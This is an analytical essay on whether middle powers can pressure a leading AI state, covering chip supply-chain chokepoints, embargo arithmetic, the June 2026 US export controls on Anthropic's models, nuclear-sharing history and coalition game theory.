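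### How an AI chip is made

A chip plant starts with a wafer of very pure silicon and coats it with photoresist, a light-sensitive chemical. A lithography machine projects a circuit pattern onto the coating. The plant washes away part of the photoresist, etches the circuit and repeats the process for the next layer. The finished processor goes into a package with stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which feed it data.

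In *Challenges to Chokepoints*, Dylan explains why rivals struggle to copy the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. Each light source has more than 450,000 parts, and only the German company Zeiss makes the mirrors. Japan's Canon has tried stamping circuits onto wafers instead, but the stamps wear out.

Taiwan's TSMC earned a record 72.5% of the world's contract chipmaking revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). South Korea's Samsung was second with 5.9%, according to the Tribune's *TSMCs global foundry market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026).

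South Korean companies dominate the memory market. SK hynix took 50% of high-bandwidth memory revenue in the same quarter, Samsung 33% and the American company Micron 18%, according to EconoTimes' *Samsung Narrows SK hynix's HBM Revenue Lead as Share Reaches 33%* (2026). The two Korean companies also took 67% of third-quarter revenue from DRAM, the wider class of working memory, according to The Korea Times' *Samsung retains top spots in global DRAM market in Q3* (2026).

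Japan supplies chemicals and equipment. In 2019 it made 70% to 90% of three chemicals used in memory chips and screens, including photoresist, according to Modern Diplomacy's *The Tech Cold War* (2026).

All four countries depend on the United States in ways that limit how freely they can use these positions.

| Country | What it could withhold | What limits its freedom |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | EUV machines and their maintenance | An American licence, a light source made in San Diego, and NATO protection |
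| Taiwan | Finished AI chips | American designs and equipment, and American support against China |
| South Korea | High-bandwidth memory | An American competitor, and American protection against North Korea |
| Japan | Chemicals and chipmaking equipment | American protection against China and North Korea |

### What a threat would cost

An ally might warn Washington that it will stop supplying the chip industry if it loses access to frontier AI. Taiwan's threat would work fastest, because AI companies would get no new chips after shipments already in transit arrived. South Korea could also stop production quickly by withholding memory. IT之家's *Counterpoint：三季度全球 DRAM 营收逼近 2000 亿美元，同比大增 369% 实现超级周期* (2026) reports that the main new memory plants will not start production until 2028, so other suppliers could not soon fill the gap.

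The Dutch threat would work more slowly. If the Netherlands refused to sell new machines, chip plants could keep using the ones they had but could not expand. Refusing to maintain the old machines would do more, because without maintenance Chinese plants would produce fewer usable chips within 12 to 18 months, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026).

A general Dutch embargo would also hurt Taiwan and South Korea first, because most advanced plants are there. The Netherlands could avoid this by withholding machines only from plants in the United States. This would barely affect the supply of chips that year, but it would slow American efforts to stop relying on Taiwan for chips.

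The country that stops selling loses money immediately. TSMC's sales in the second quarter were about $40 billion, or roughly $440 million a day, and most were to American companies. Those companies would still have their existing chips, although their share prices would probably fall on the first day.

Washington could respond with tariffs on the ally's other exports. It could also forbid American firms to supply ASML or TSMC, which would cripple both, or threaten to withdraw military protection. Few Taiwanese governments would risk losing that protection to keep a software contract. American production would take years to build but would permanently end the ally's leverage. TSMC already makes some advanced chips in Arizona, though it still needs Dutch machines.

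Dylan, who used to lead policy work at Britain's AI Security Institute, sets three conditions for leverage. The leading state must be unable to replace the product easily, it must lose more from an embargo than the middle power does, and the middle power must be able to withstand retaliation for long enough. The last condition is especially demanding. Suppose an ally would lose 60 units without frontier access, and 20 units in sales if it imposed an embargo. The embargo is worthwhile if it has more than a one-in-three chance of restoring access. If the ally would lose another 30 units to retaliation, the chance must exceed 83%.

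An ally may do better without explicitly threatening an embargo. *Governing AI in the Shadow of Giants* (Draudt-Véjares and Lee, 2026) describes South Korea as siding with Washington to build industrial and geopolitical leverage. Its memory chips then give Washington a reason to treat it well.

### Who directed the restrictions on China

The Netherlands has already used its chokepoint against China, but mostly because the United States wanted it to. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reports that the Dutch government, under heavy American pressure, blocked ASML's first sale of an EUV machine to China in 2019. Chinese companies then bought older machines that use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light.

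In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of chipmaking equipment to China and pressed its allies to do the same. It reached an unpublished deal with the Netherlands in January 2023, and the Dutch began requiring export licences for the best deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines that year. Japan also restricted exports in 2023. Clingendael, a Dutch research institute, says these measures aimed to stop ASML, Canon and Nikon from selling their best machines to China.

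The Dutch may have got less in return than it seemed. American toolmakers had accepted restrictions first, and ASML could keep shipping some of the restricted machines for several months. China's share of ASML's sales rose from 14% in 2022 to 29% in 2023. But former American and Dutch officials told Dylan in interviews that the two governments had agreed the timetable in advance, and that the Dutch revoked some licences after American officials complained about the number of shipments.

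In October 2023 Washington went further and claimed authority over some less advanced Dutch machines because they contained American parts. The Dutch adopted matching rules 11 months later. From the start, Washington could also have used its foreign direct product rule, which lets it control foreign goods made with American technology. Former American officials told Dylan that they held back mainly because they valued the alliance. None mentioned fear of Dutch retaliation.

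Other writers rate Dutch power more highly. Bradford, Li and Waxman (2025) think ASML gives Europe great leverage, and a commentary from Bond University argues that the United States does not control the most important lever in its contest with China. Dylan's interviews are better evidence of how American officials made decisions. But the Dutch never threatened to cut off the United States, so nobody knows how Washington would have reacted. The Dutch also had only some Chinese sales at stake, whereas a government that feared permanent domination might take much bigger risks.

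The Dutch are now resisting more openly. The MATCH Act, a bill introduced in Congress in April 2026, would require allies to stop selling China most of the DUV machines it can still buy and to stop maintaining those it already has. If they refused, Washington could impose the restrictions itself. The Dutch trade minister went to Washington in June to argue against the bill (The Straits Times, *Netherlands lobbies US to drop chip curbs targeting ASML sales*). In late November the Dutch government still thought the bill went too far (Stan, 2026, *Dutch minister says US chip curbs bill puts Europe at a disadvantage*). In December Congress was considering whether to add it to the annual defence bill, which almost always passes.

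In 2019, Japan acted without American direction when it restricted exports of the three chemicals to South Korea during a dispute over reparations for colonial rule. South Korean companies found other suppliers and expanded domestic production, and Japan lifted the restrictions in 2023. A middle power can therefore restrict exports on its own, but its customers may respond by reducing their dependence on it.

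China has responded in the same way. Hindustan Times' *Not all America’s new chip curbs on China are well-advised* (2026) cites an estimate that China has at least 340 DUV machines, more than twice as many as at the end of 2023. Local companies' share of Chinese spending on chipmaking tools has risen from under 10% in 2021 to over 25%. But the restrictions still hurt, because only about 40% of the advanced chips China makes with these older DUV machines are usable, compared with the usual 80%.

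A threat deters the other side only if they know about it in advance, but the warning gives them time to stockpile. American AI companies would find stockpiling harder than China did, because they are already competing for scarce memory and processors.

If China became the leading state, allies would have less to withhold, since they already refuse to sell it EUV machines. They could still stop maintaining its DUV machines or restrict its supply of purified silicon, about 69% of which comes from Germany and South Korea (Bennett School, 2026). They could also offer to sell China the machines it wants in return for limits on its AI.

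### How much an embargo takes away

An embargo stops a leader's stock of chips from growing but doesn't take away the chips it already has. If the stock would otherwise double every year, the leader ends a one-year embargo with half the chips it would have had. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the actual growth rate higher in November 2026, at 2.6 times a year, so an embargo would leave the leader even further short.

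| Length of embargo | Share of expected stock left if it would double every year | Share left if it would grow 2.6 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 71% | 62% |
| 1 year | 50% | 38% |
| 2 years | 25% | 15% |

The effect would also start late, because companies take time to install the chips they buy. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that by the end of 2025 companies had bought AI chips equivalent to 20 million Nvidia H100s, of which perhaps 12 to 16 million were in use. If all sales had stopped then, working computing power would still have grown by 25% to 67%.

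The leader could also move chips from other work to its most important AI project. Epoch AI estimates that the five best-equipped AI developers used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. If a country's leading laboratories had 40% of its chips and the government raised their share to 80%, their computing power would double without any new chips. That would make up for an embargo that kept the country's computing power from doubling that year, so the embargo would not slow the race to superintelligence during that year, though the rest of the economy would suffer.

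Selling the chips to China instead would put more pressure on Washington, but not quickly. Even if the American stock of chips stopped growing and China's doubled every year, China would need about three to four years to close a 7- to 16-fold gap.

### Why the threat weakens during an intelligence explosion

AI improves through both more chips and better methods, and an embargo directly stops only the supply of chips. Suppose a leader needs a 16-fold improvement, or four doublings, to reach superintelligence, with more chips providing one doubling a year and better methods providing the rest.

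| How quickly better methods double AI's capability | Time needed with new chips | Time needed under an embargo | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every year | 2 years | 4 years | 2 years |
| Every month | 3.7 months | 4 months | About 9 days |

At the slower pace, the embargo gives everyone two more years to negotiate, so the leader has good reason to make concessions. During a fast intelligence explosion, the leader could ignore the embargo and have superintelligence before the lost deliveries mattered. It might not notice the nine-day delay, since it would still be installing chips it had bought earlier.

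This calculation assumes that developing better methods doesn't require more chips. But AI researchers test their ideas by running experiments, and automated researchers would probably run far more of them. If a shortage of chips held up those experiments, an embargo could slow or even prevent the explosion. Epoch AI points out that companies can keep researching and training new models with a fixed amount of computing power, but nobody knows how fast they could progress.

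An embargo would therefore be most useful before AI takes over AI research. If the leader had half as many chips at that point as it would otherwise have, it would have fewer automated researchers and could run fewer experiments. Davidson of Forethought warns that allies will have less leverage the longer they wait, and advises them to keep pressing their demands. But an early embargo is hard to justify to voters, who would pay for it before they saw the danger.

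Even if chips became important again once software progress slowed, the leader might by then have cyberweapons that could disable the allies' chip plants, or robots that could build new plants at home.

### Factories, energy, data centres and markets

Middle powers have other assets that the leading state might need for longer. Leicht advises them to look for bottlenecks between AI progress and its effects in the real world. For example, a superintelligent AI might design an excellent robot in an afternoon, but factories would still have to make the motors and batteries.

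If the leader had a sixth of the world's factories and doubled them every year while everyone else's stayed the same, it would match the rest of the world in a little over two years. Foreign factories could therefore remain useful to the leader for some time after a chip embargo stopped working. The leader could shorten that time by buying from China or concentrating on weapons. It would also need only enough factories to overpower other countries.

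Host countries could hurt the leader faster by switching off its foreign data centres than by any embargo, because the leader is already using those chips. If 15% of the leader's computing power were abroad, hosts could cut off all of that share in a day. An embargo would take almost three months to cause the same shortfall, even if the leader had no chips waiting for installation. But the threat would no longer give hosts bargaining power once the leader had enough computing power at home.

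Energy gives less leverage than it seems to, because most countries with cheap electricity cannot send it across an ocean. They can use it to attract data centres, but their influence lasts about as long as the leader needs those sites. Minerals may stay valuable for longer, since even a superintelligent AI cannot move an ore deposit, though it might find a substitute for the mineral.

The influence that comes from having a large market would probably fade first. AI companies need customers to help pay for their data centres, so regulation that slows sales can hurt them within months, but a government with sole control of superintelligence could pay for the data centres itself. In *The Awareness Gap*, Leicht suggests that countries left behind by AI might use such regulation to slow its progress, and describes restrictions on ASML's machines as a possible "desperation move".

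## Whether a patron goes on sharing

A weaker ally has two opposite fears about its patron, as the political scientist Glenn Snyder explained in *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics* (1984). One is abandonment, in which the patron leaves the ally to face an enemy alone or stops giving the help it promised. The other is entrapment, in which the patron drags the ally into a war the ally has no interest in fighting. Reducing one danger tends to increase the other, because an ally that backs its patron in every dispute is harder to abandon but more likely to end up in the patron's wars.

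Snyder expected abandonment to be rare when two superpowers dominate the world, because each would defend its allies out of self-interest, to keep them away from its rival. That incentive still gives American allies some protection while China is a serious competitor. But a patron can stop sharing its AI while keeping its treaties and troops in place.

### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic first showed its Mythos model to a small group in April 2026. The model was so good at finding security flaws that the company wanted trusted organisations to repair their systems before attackers had anything similar. Around the start of June it extended access to about 150 organisations in some 15 countries. Clubic's *L'Europe a besoin de l'IA américaine... et c'est justement le problème* lists France, Germany, Italy, Japan, India, Australia and South Korea among those countries. Anthropic then released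 Fable 5, a version for the public that refused cybersecurity tasks.

On Friday 12 June, the same week as that release, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it needed a licence to let any foreign national, including its own employees, use either model anywhere in the world. Anthropic had less than 90 minutes to comply, according to Gizmodo, and it disabled both models for everyone that night.

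On 26 June Lutnick let a list of "trusted" organisations use Mythos again. All of them were American, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Around the same time, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners, reportedly at the government's request. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both Anthropic models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. The government later dropped the limits on OpenAI too.

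Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that a particular company needs an export licence. Just Security notes that the Commerce Department has often used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* identifies two legal grounds in the June letter. One lets the department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets it require a licence for an item if there is an unacceptable risk that it will reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

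Lawyers question whether export law covers remote use of a model that stays on American servers. According to the Harvard Law Review, the bureau in charge of export controls has said that potential access to technology does not count as releasing it. But even if a court eventually ruled that the law doesn't cover remote use, an ally would have lost access in the meantime.

### Why Washington did it

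Lutnick gave no reason in the letter, according to The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. Anthropic believed officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, traces the warning about the safeguards to a researcher at Amazon, whose chief executive passed it on.

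Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export-control bureau, told Congress in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks of spreading the model (S&P Global, 2026). A Pentagon official had earlier listed "international partners and allies" among those whose security the government was putting first, according to LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access*.

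Leicht blames domestic cybersecurity worries. He thinks officials used the strongest tool available at short notice and that allies were "mere collateral damage". Kessler's testimony partly supports this view. He said such letters don't need approval from the State Department, the part of the government most likely to speak up for allies.

Punto Informatico's *Leader politici vogliono usare i modelli di Anthropic* reports another explanation, citing sources who told Wired that Washington acted because Anthropic had given Mythos to SK Telecom, a company in allied South Korea that American officials linked to China. A spokesperson called the claim false. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, mentions a similar report about a group linked to China, but warns that it had a single source and that Anthropic said officials never raised the issue.

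Kessler's explanation fits both accounts, but the two accounts have different implications for allies. If a leak was the problem, allies could make another cut-off less likely by guarding the models better. They would still depend on each other, because one careless company could end access for all of them. If the problem was domestic, better behaviour by allies would not have helped.

### What allies have obtained since

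The European Union responded by calling for "technological sovereignty", and Mark Carney warned of relying on a few American companies, according to Semafor's *White House’s Anthropic block set to dominate G7*. The leaders of the G7, a group of rich democracies, met in France three days after the order. French President Emmanuel Macron told them that if Washington could cut off access overnight, American AI companies would suffer too. Several delegations discussed with Lutnick a "trusted partner" status that could apply to countries or companies (Republic World's *G7 Leaders Discuss ‘Trusted Partners’ Access to Cutting-Edge US AI Models*), but the summit ended without a deal.

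Allies have since obtained access case by case. In September the EU's cybersecurity agency received Mythos 5, more than three months after Anthropic first proposed sharing it. The agency did not receive the newer Mythos 5.1. Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute did not get Mythos 5.1 either. Washington had also asked American developers not to show the institute unreleased models. It dropped that request in October, according to a Telegraph story summarised in *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026).

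None of this guarantees continued access. In the text reprinted by Tulsa Today, the ten governments that signed November's declaration recognised the importance of "mutually beneficial access to emerging technologies" but did not promise it. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* explains that a June executive order sets up a voluntary arrangement in which the American government sees new models before any other trusted partner. The Commerce Department can withdraw access again, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026).

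An interruption, like the lag of open models, sets an ally back further when AI improves quickly. If capability doubles every four months, the frontier advances by about 11% in 18 days and 68% in three months. If it doubled every month, the frontier would be 1.5 times as capable after 18 days and eight times after three months. A delay that an ally can tolerate today could then be almost as bad as a permanent cut-off.

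### Britain loses access to the bomb

Britain lost access to a decisive technology for much longer. In 1941 it was ahead of the United States in atomic research, and a committee of its scientists had concluded that a uranium bomb was feasible. That October, President Roosevelt suggested a joint effort, but the British hesitated, partly because they thought they would give more than they gained. Within a year the American project was much larger than theirs. In July 1942 Sir John Anderson, the minister responsible, warned Churchill that Britain's early work was a "dwindling asset", and by January 1943 the Americans had largely stopped sharing.

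Churchill restored cooperation through the Quebec Agreement, which he and Roosevelt signed on 19 August 1943. The two countries promised never to use the bomb against each other, and not to use it against anyone else or pass on its secrets without each other's consent. In return, Britain let the president decide what commercial benefits it would get after the war. British scientists then went to work on the American project. In September 1944 the two leaders agreed to continue full collaboration after the war unless both decided to end it.

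Both agreements were secret. After Roosevelt died in April 1945, American officials could not find his copy of the second one. Congress did not know about either agreement when it passed the McMahon Act, which President Truman signed on 1 August 1946. The main argument over the act was about whether soldiers or civilians should control atomic energy. But the discovery of a Soviet spy ring in Canada, to which a British physicist had passed secrets, strengthened the case for secrecy. The act banned sharing information about atomic weapons with any other country, including Britain.

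Domestic politics and a leak through an ally both helped end sharing in 1946. The competing explanations for the June 2026 order could likewise both be partly right.

### Building alone and getting back in

British ministers decided they could not rely on the United States. In October 1946 the foreign secretary, Ernest Bevin, told colleagues that Britain needed a bomb with a "bloody Union Jack on top of it". A small group of ministers secretly approved developing the bomb in January 1947. The scientists had a head start because many had worked on the American bomb.

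Britain also had rights to Belgian Congo uranium that the Americans needed. In January 1948 it let the United States have the Congo's output for two years and gave up its right to be consulted before the Americans used the bomb. In exchange it got only limited information, which excluded weapons design.

Britain soon had reason to miss that right. American bombers had been based in England since the summer of 1948, so the Soviet Union was likely to attack Britain in any war with the United States. In November 1950 Truman told reporters that using the atomic bomb in Korea was under active consideration. Clement Attlee, the British prime minister, flew to Washington to object. Truman said he would consult Britain, but his advisers kept any firm promise out of the written statement. Britain faced both of Snyder's dangers at once, because the Americans would not share the bomb but might drag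 Britain into a nuclear war.

On 3 October 1952 Britain tested its own atomic bomb off the coast of Western Australia, but the United States still did not resume full sharing. In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, and President Eisenhower and Prime Minister Harold Macmillan agreed to work together more closely. Two weeks later, Britain successfully tested a hydrogen bomb. In July 1958 Congress allowed the government to share weapon designs with allies that had already made "substantial progress" on their own. Only Britain qualified, and the two governments signed a Mutual Defence Agreement on 3 July. In 2024 they removed its expiry date.

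Having a bomb was therefore a legal condition of renewed sharing, and Britain would probably not have regained full access without one. But Britain had tested its bomb almost six years before the agreement, so that alone was not enough. Sputnik made the Americans want more help, and Britain had agreed to host 60 of their Thor missiles. Trust mattered too, since France got no comparable agreement after it tested its own bomb in 1960.

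A middle power could regain frontier access in the same way only if it built an AI of its own that was good enough to interest the leading state. It would probably have less time to do this than the 12 years Britain had.

Renewed access also made Britain more dependent. It abandoned its own long-range missile in 1960 and planned to buy an American one, Skybolt, which the United States cancelled in 1962. Macmillan persuaded President Kennedy to sell Britain Polaris missiles instead. Kennedy agreed partly because he did not want to humiliate a close ally, which is a less dependable reason to share than needing that ally's help.

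### American bombs on allied soil

Most NATO members had no nuclear weapons of their own to bargain with. From the mid-1950s, the United States tried to ease their doubts about its protection by keeping nuclear weapons in Europe, and by 1971 it had about 7,300 there. Some allied air forces trained to drop American bombs, but American soldiers guarded the bombs and only the president could authorize their use.

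Stationing American troops and nuclear weapons in allied countries made abandonment less likely, because a Soviet invasion would quickly run into those forces. It also gave the Soviet Union more reason to attack the host countries, and it did not give those countries a bomb they could use if the president refused to use American ones.

In the early 1960s the United States proposed a multilateral force that would share more with its allies. The main version would have had 25 ships carrying 200 Polaris missiles, with crews from several NATO countries. West Germany was the most interested, Britain was sceptical and France was opposed. The United States would have kept a veto over firing the missiles, so critics asked what its allies would gain. President Johnson stopped pushing the plan in December 1964.

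NATO then settled for consultation. In December 1966 it created the Nuclear Planning Group, in which defence ministers learn about American plans and help write guidelines for using the weapons. West Germany got a say in planning, although the American president still made the final decision on using them.

These arrangements have rough equivalents in AI:

| Nuclear arrangement | What the ally got | Who could authorise use | AI equivalent |
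|---|---|---|---|
| The 1958 agreement with Britain | Designs and materials for its own weapons | The British government | A copy of the frontier model to run on its own chips |
| American bombs at allied bases | Training and aircraft to deliver them | The American president, with the host's cooperation | A frontier model in a local data centre that only Americans can unlock |
| The multilateral force, which NATO never built | A share in the ships and crews | The participants jointly, with an American veto | A jointly owned model that Washington can switch off |
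| The Nuclear Planning Group | Information and a say in planning | The American president | Advance notice of restrictions and a say in the rules |

Allies are now asking for something like the last of these. Omran Sharaf, an Emirati assistant foreign minister, told Axios that trusted partners should take part in designing the controls "rather than having something that gets imposed". Washington would give up little by forming a planning group for AI. Such a group might also have prevented some of the damage in June, if officials had heard from allies before choosing such a broad order. But it could not stop a government that had decided to keep its best AI for itself.

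### South Korea gives up its fallback

A patron can also use an ally's dependence to stop it from building a fallback. In 1969 President Nixon announced that Asian allies should do more to defend themselves, and by 1971 he had withdrawn about 20,000 of the roughly 60,000 American troops in South Korea. President Park Chung-hee responded by starting a secret nuclear weapons programme, for which he wanted the French plutonium plant.

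After India's nuclear test in 1974, American officials looked more closely at what other countries were buying. They threatened to block financing for a South Korean power reactor, pressed France and Canada to withhold technology, and warned Park that he was endangering the whole security relationship. He cancelled the French plant in January 1976. His concession did not stop President Carter from taking office a year later with a plan to withdraw all American ground troops from South Korea. Opposition from Congress and new estimates of North Korea's strength led Carter to suspend the plan in 1979.

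South Korea's remaining option to build a nuclear bomb may help it get more attention from Washington. In April 2023, after polls found that most South Koreans wanted their own nuclear weapons, the United States agreed to set up a joint group to consult on nuclear planning, and South Korea reaffirmed that it would not build a bomb.

Washington could similarly offer an ally access to frontier AI in exchange for giving up its own AI project. The ally would take a bigger risk than Park did, because it might be too far behind to restart the project if the access ended.

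### Sharing after one state has won

Anglo-American sharing depended heavily on a common enemy. The two countries worked together against Germany and Japan, stopped within a year of victory, and resumed fully after Sputnik. A state with sole control of superintelligence might no longer have a rival that could threaten it or win over its allies. Snyder's reason for expecting superpowers to stand by their allies would then disappear, though it would partly survive if Russia or China could still deter the leader with nuclear weapons.

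Other shared dangers might remain, such as terrorists using AI to design a virus. But these could make the leader less willing to share, because every extra user is another possible leak. The law Lutnick cited in June 2026 was meant to keep technology from hostile intelligence services, but he also used it to cut off allies.

The leader might want foreign factories, minerals and sites for a while, but allied scientists would soon have little to offer. In 1958 the Americans could learn from British weapon designers who had solved some problems in their own way, but a superintelligent AI could probably work out for itself anything an ally's laboratory had discovered.

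Sharing would, however, cost the leader much less. From 1948 to 1952 the United States gave Western Europe about $13 billion through the Marshall Plan, while the McMahon Act kept American atomic secrets from Britain. A state with superintelligence could likewise give its allies medicines, energy and robots but keep the system that designed them. The allies might become very rich and still be unable to refuse the leader's demands.

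An ally that wanted more independence would need its own copy of the model, running on chips the leader could not switch off. This would be closest to what Britain got in 1958, though the copy would soon fall behind unless the leader kept updating it. The ally would have to negotiate for the copy and the updates while the leader still had a rival and needed help.

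## Whether weaker states can hold a coalition together

A group of middle powers could ask a superpower for much more than one ally could, but each government has to decide whether to join before it knows how many others will. Suppose a country gains 6 if it joins a coalition that succeeds and loses 4 if the coalition fails, because it has given up trade and annoyed a superpower. A country that stays out gains and loses nothing either way. If p is the chance of success, joining is worth 6p − 4(1 − p) on average, which is positive only when p is above 40%.

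The chance of success also depends on how many countries join. Suppose there are ten possible members and each adds 5 percentage points to that chance. If all ten join, the coalition has a 50% chance and each country is better off as a member. If three drop out, the chance falls to 35%, and the other seven would be better off leaving too. The same ten governments could therefore form a lasting coalition or none at all, depending on whether they expect each other to take part.

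### Thresholds, free riders and penalties

Signing early is safer if an agreement takes effect only once enough countries have signed, as with the agreement to prevent superintelligence. Suppose there is a 50% chance that enough countries will sign, a full-sized coalition would succeed 60% of the time, and a smaller one would fail. Without a threshold, the overall chance of success is 30%, so joining loses 1 on average (6 × 0.3 − 4 × 0.7). With a threshold, a signatory loses nothing if too few others sign and gains 2 on average if enough do (6 × 0.6 − 4 × 0.4). Since each outcome is equally likely, signing gains 1 on average. A government then only has to judge whether a full-sized coalition would work.

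A superpower can weaken this protection by punishing countries as soon as they sign. If a signatory loses 2 from this punishment whenever the treaty fails to take effect, signing is worth nothing on average.

The example also assumes that outsiders gain nothing. That would be true of an AI system that only members could use, but a coalition that prevented superintelligence would protect outsiders too. The table shows the choice for a small country whose membership would raise the chance of success from 60% to 70%.

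| What outsiders get | Value of joining | Value of staying out | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 | 0 | Join |
| The full benefit of 6 if the coalition succeeds | 3 | 3.6 | Stay out |
| The same benefit, but members' trade penalties cost them 1 | 3 | 2.6 | Join |
| The same benefit and penalties, but a superpower pays them 1 to stay out | 3 | 3.6 | Stay out |

A country that controls a chokepoint has less reason to leave the work to others. If its membership raised the coalition's chance of success from 60% to 80%, joining would be worth 4, and the country would join even without trade penalties.

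Penalties work best when the coalition is already large, since an outsider loses little by being shut out of a few small markets. A superpower can start rewarding outsiders well before the coalition reaches that size. For example, Washington could offer one government at a time the "trusted partner" status from June's G7 talks. Japan Today's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access* describes that status as a way to use American models for cyber defence.

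### Too far ahead to balance against

The American political scientist William Wohlforth thinks states stop balancing against a leader that is far enough ahead. In *The Stability of a Unipolar World* (1999), he argued that the United States had a larger lead in economic, military and technological power than any other leading state in modern history. Other countries could not match it without an enormous effort, and alliances are much worse than single states at using their power together, because members disagree and leave the work to each other. A country that armed itself to challenge the United States would also frighten its neighbours first, and they might turn to Washington for help.

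Events after 1991 mostly support his view. France, Germany and Russia opposed the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, but they did not form a military alliance to stop it. China did become a serious rival, but through its own growth rather than through an alliance. Its economy grew from about a ninth the size of America's in 1999 to almost two-thirds in 2024. A lead in superintelligence might leave other countries no time to catch up that way.

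In the game above, a growing lead lowers p. If the leader became so hard to pressure that each of the ten members added only 3 percentage points, the chance of success would be 30% and the coalition would break up. It could break up well before the leader had a decisive strategic advantage, because governments would leave once they believed resistance was hopeless.

The MIRI Technical Governance Team's *The Coalition* (2025) is more optimistic about cooperation, because rivals have often worked together against a serious enough threat. In China, the Nationalists and Communists suspended their civil war to fight Japan. Most of the coalitions it lists included a great power, but the alliance of Greek city-states that fought off Persia in 480–479 BC did not. Even then, many Greek cities stayed neutral or sided with Persia, and Athens and Sparta were at war with each other about 20 years later.

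MIRI's team accepts that such coalitions last only as long as the threat, and that the danger from superintelligence may look less clear than an invading army. A middle-power coalition would therefore be most likely to form after governments became frightened but before the leader was too far ahead. During an intelligence explosion, that period might be very short.

### Many declarations in 2026

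On 21 September 2026, Finland and Norway launched a joint appeal for tighter control of frontier AI. The text in President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) contains three requests:

- Companies should develop transparent safety rules, including mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation.
- Governments should coordinate their standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that every region has access to scientific expertise and trusted testing.
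- UN members should explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI crosses agreed thresholds.

Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, compared the AI oversight body that Norway and Finland proposed to the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026).

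Leaders or ministers from 20 countries signed on the first day, along with the president of the European Commission. The countries were Norway, Finland, Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. Others could still sign, but the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India were not on the list.

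The 20 countries had about 15% of the world's output and 6% of its people in 2024, according to World Bank figures. They would miss both 20% thresholds in the agreement to prevent superintelligence. If the whole European Union is counted because the Commission signed, the output share rises to about 24%, but the population share stays below 10%.

They also agreed to very little. The appeal is not binding, creates no agency and does not define which capabilities would count as a threshold (Hindustan Times, 2026). It also does not ask anyone to slow down. This made it easy for governments with close ties to Washington to sign. One of them was Norway, which had joined Pax Silica in May. *Norway Joins the Pax Silica Initiative* (Norwegian Ministry of Trade, Industry and Fisheries, 2026) gives market access for Norwegian companies as a main reason for joining.

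Critics such as Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the Berlin campaign group AlgorithmWatch, wanted stronger action. He said in cash's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* that a global agreement would take years to negotiate while companies carried on. He thinks the European Union and the United States could act sooner by enforcing existing laws, with prison sentences for executives or fines in the billions.

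France organised its own declaration in November. Arab48's *مخاوف من فقدان السيطرة على الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026) reports that the American treasury secretary and leaders from eight other countries joined President Macron's video meeting. France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain signed the declaration, as did OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. Of the six countries, only France had not signed the September appeal. The text, published in the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), commits signatories to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) notes that the French announcement gave no timetable or penalties.

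Britain and Japan attended the meeting but were not among the six. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, favoured more technical exchange but said countries could take different approaches to monitoring models. Her British counterpart, Andy Burnham, had told the UN General Assembly in September that Britain would lead work on a global AI agreement, and he plans to make AI a priority when Britain chairs the G20 in 2027. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) describes Britain as "noticeably absent" from the September appeal but still well placed to coordinate middle powers. The G20 includes the United States and China, so a British-led agreement there might include the countries that matter most, but either could block it.

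Britain has also worked directly with Norway, one of the organisers. On 12 November the two countries signed a statement about sharing methods for testing AI, connecting their defence AI centres and cooperating on computing infrastructure. The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says the two ministers "committed to explore" these areas and that the statement creates no legal obligations.

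Canada and the European Union went further at their summit in Montreal on 30 October, launching an "Alliance for the Future" that covers AI models, cloud services, computing capacity, minerals, energy and defence. The Brussels Times' *Canada–EU pact targets resilience in supply chains, digital trade and LNG* reports that Canada is joining EuroHPC, which runs Europe's shared supercomputers, and that they have finished the main negotiations on a digital trade agreement. The Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, had suggested calling the relationship "associate membership" for Canada, but some member states resisted, reportedly led by Germany, and the leaders left the phrase out of their statement (Anews' *EU, Canada launch new alliance for future with deals on defense* (2026)).

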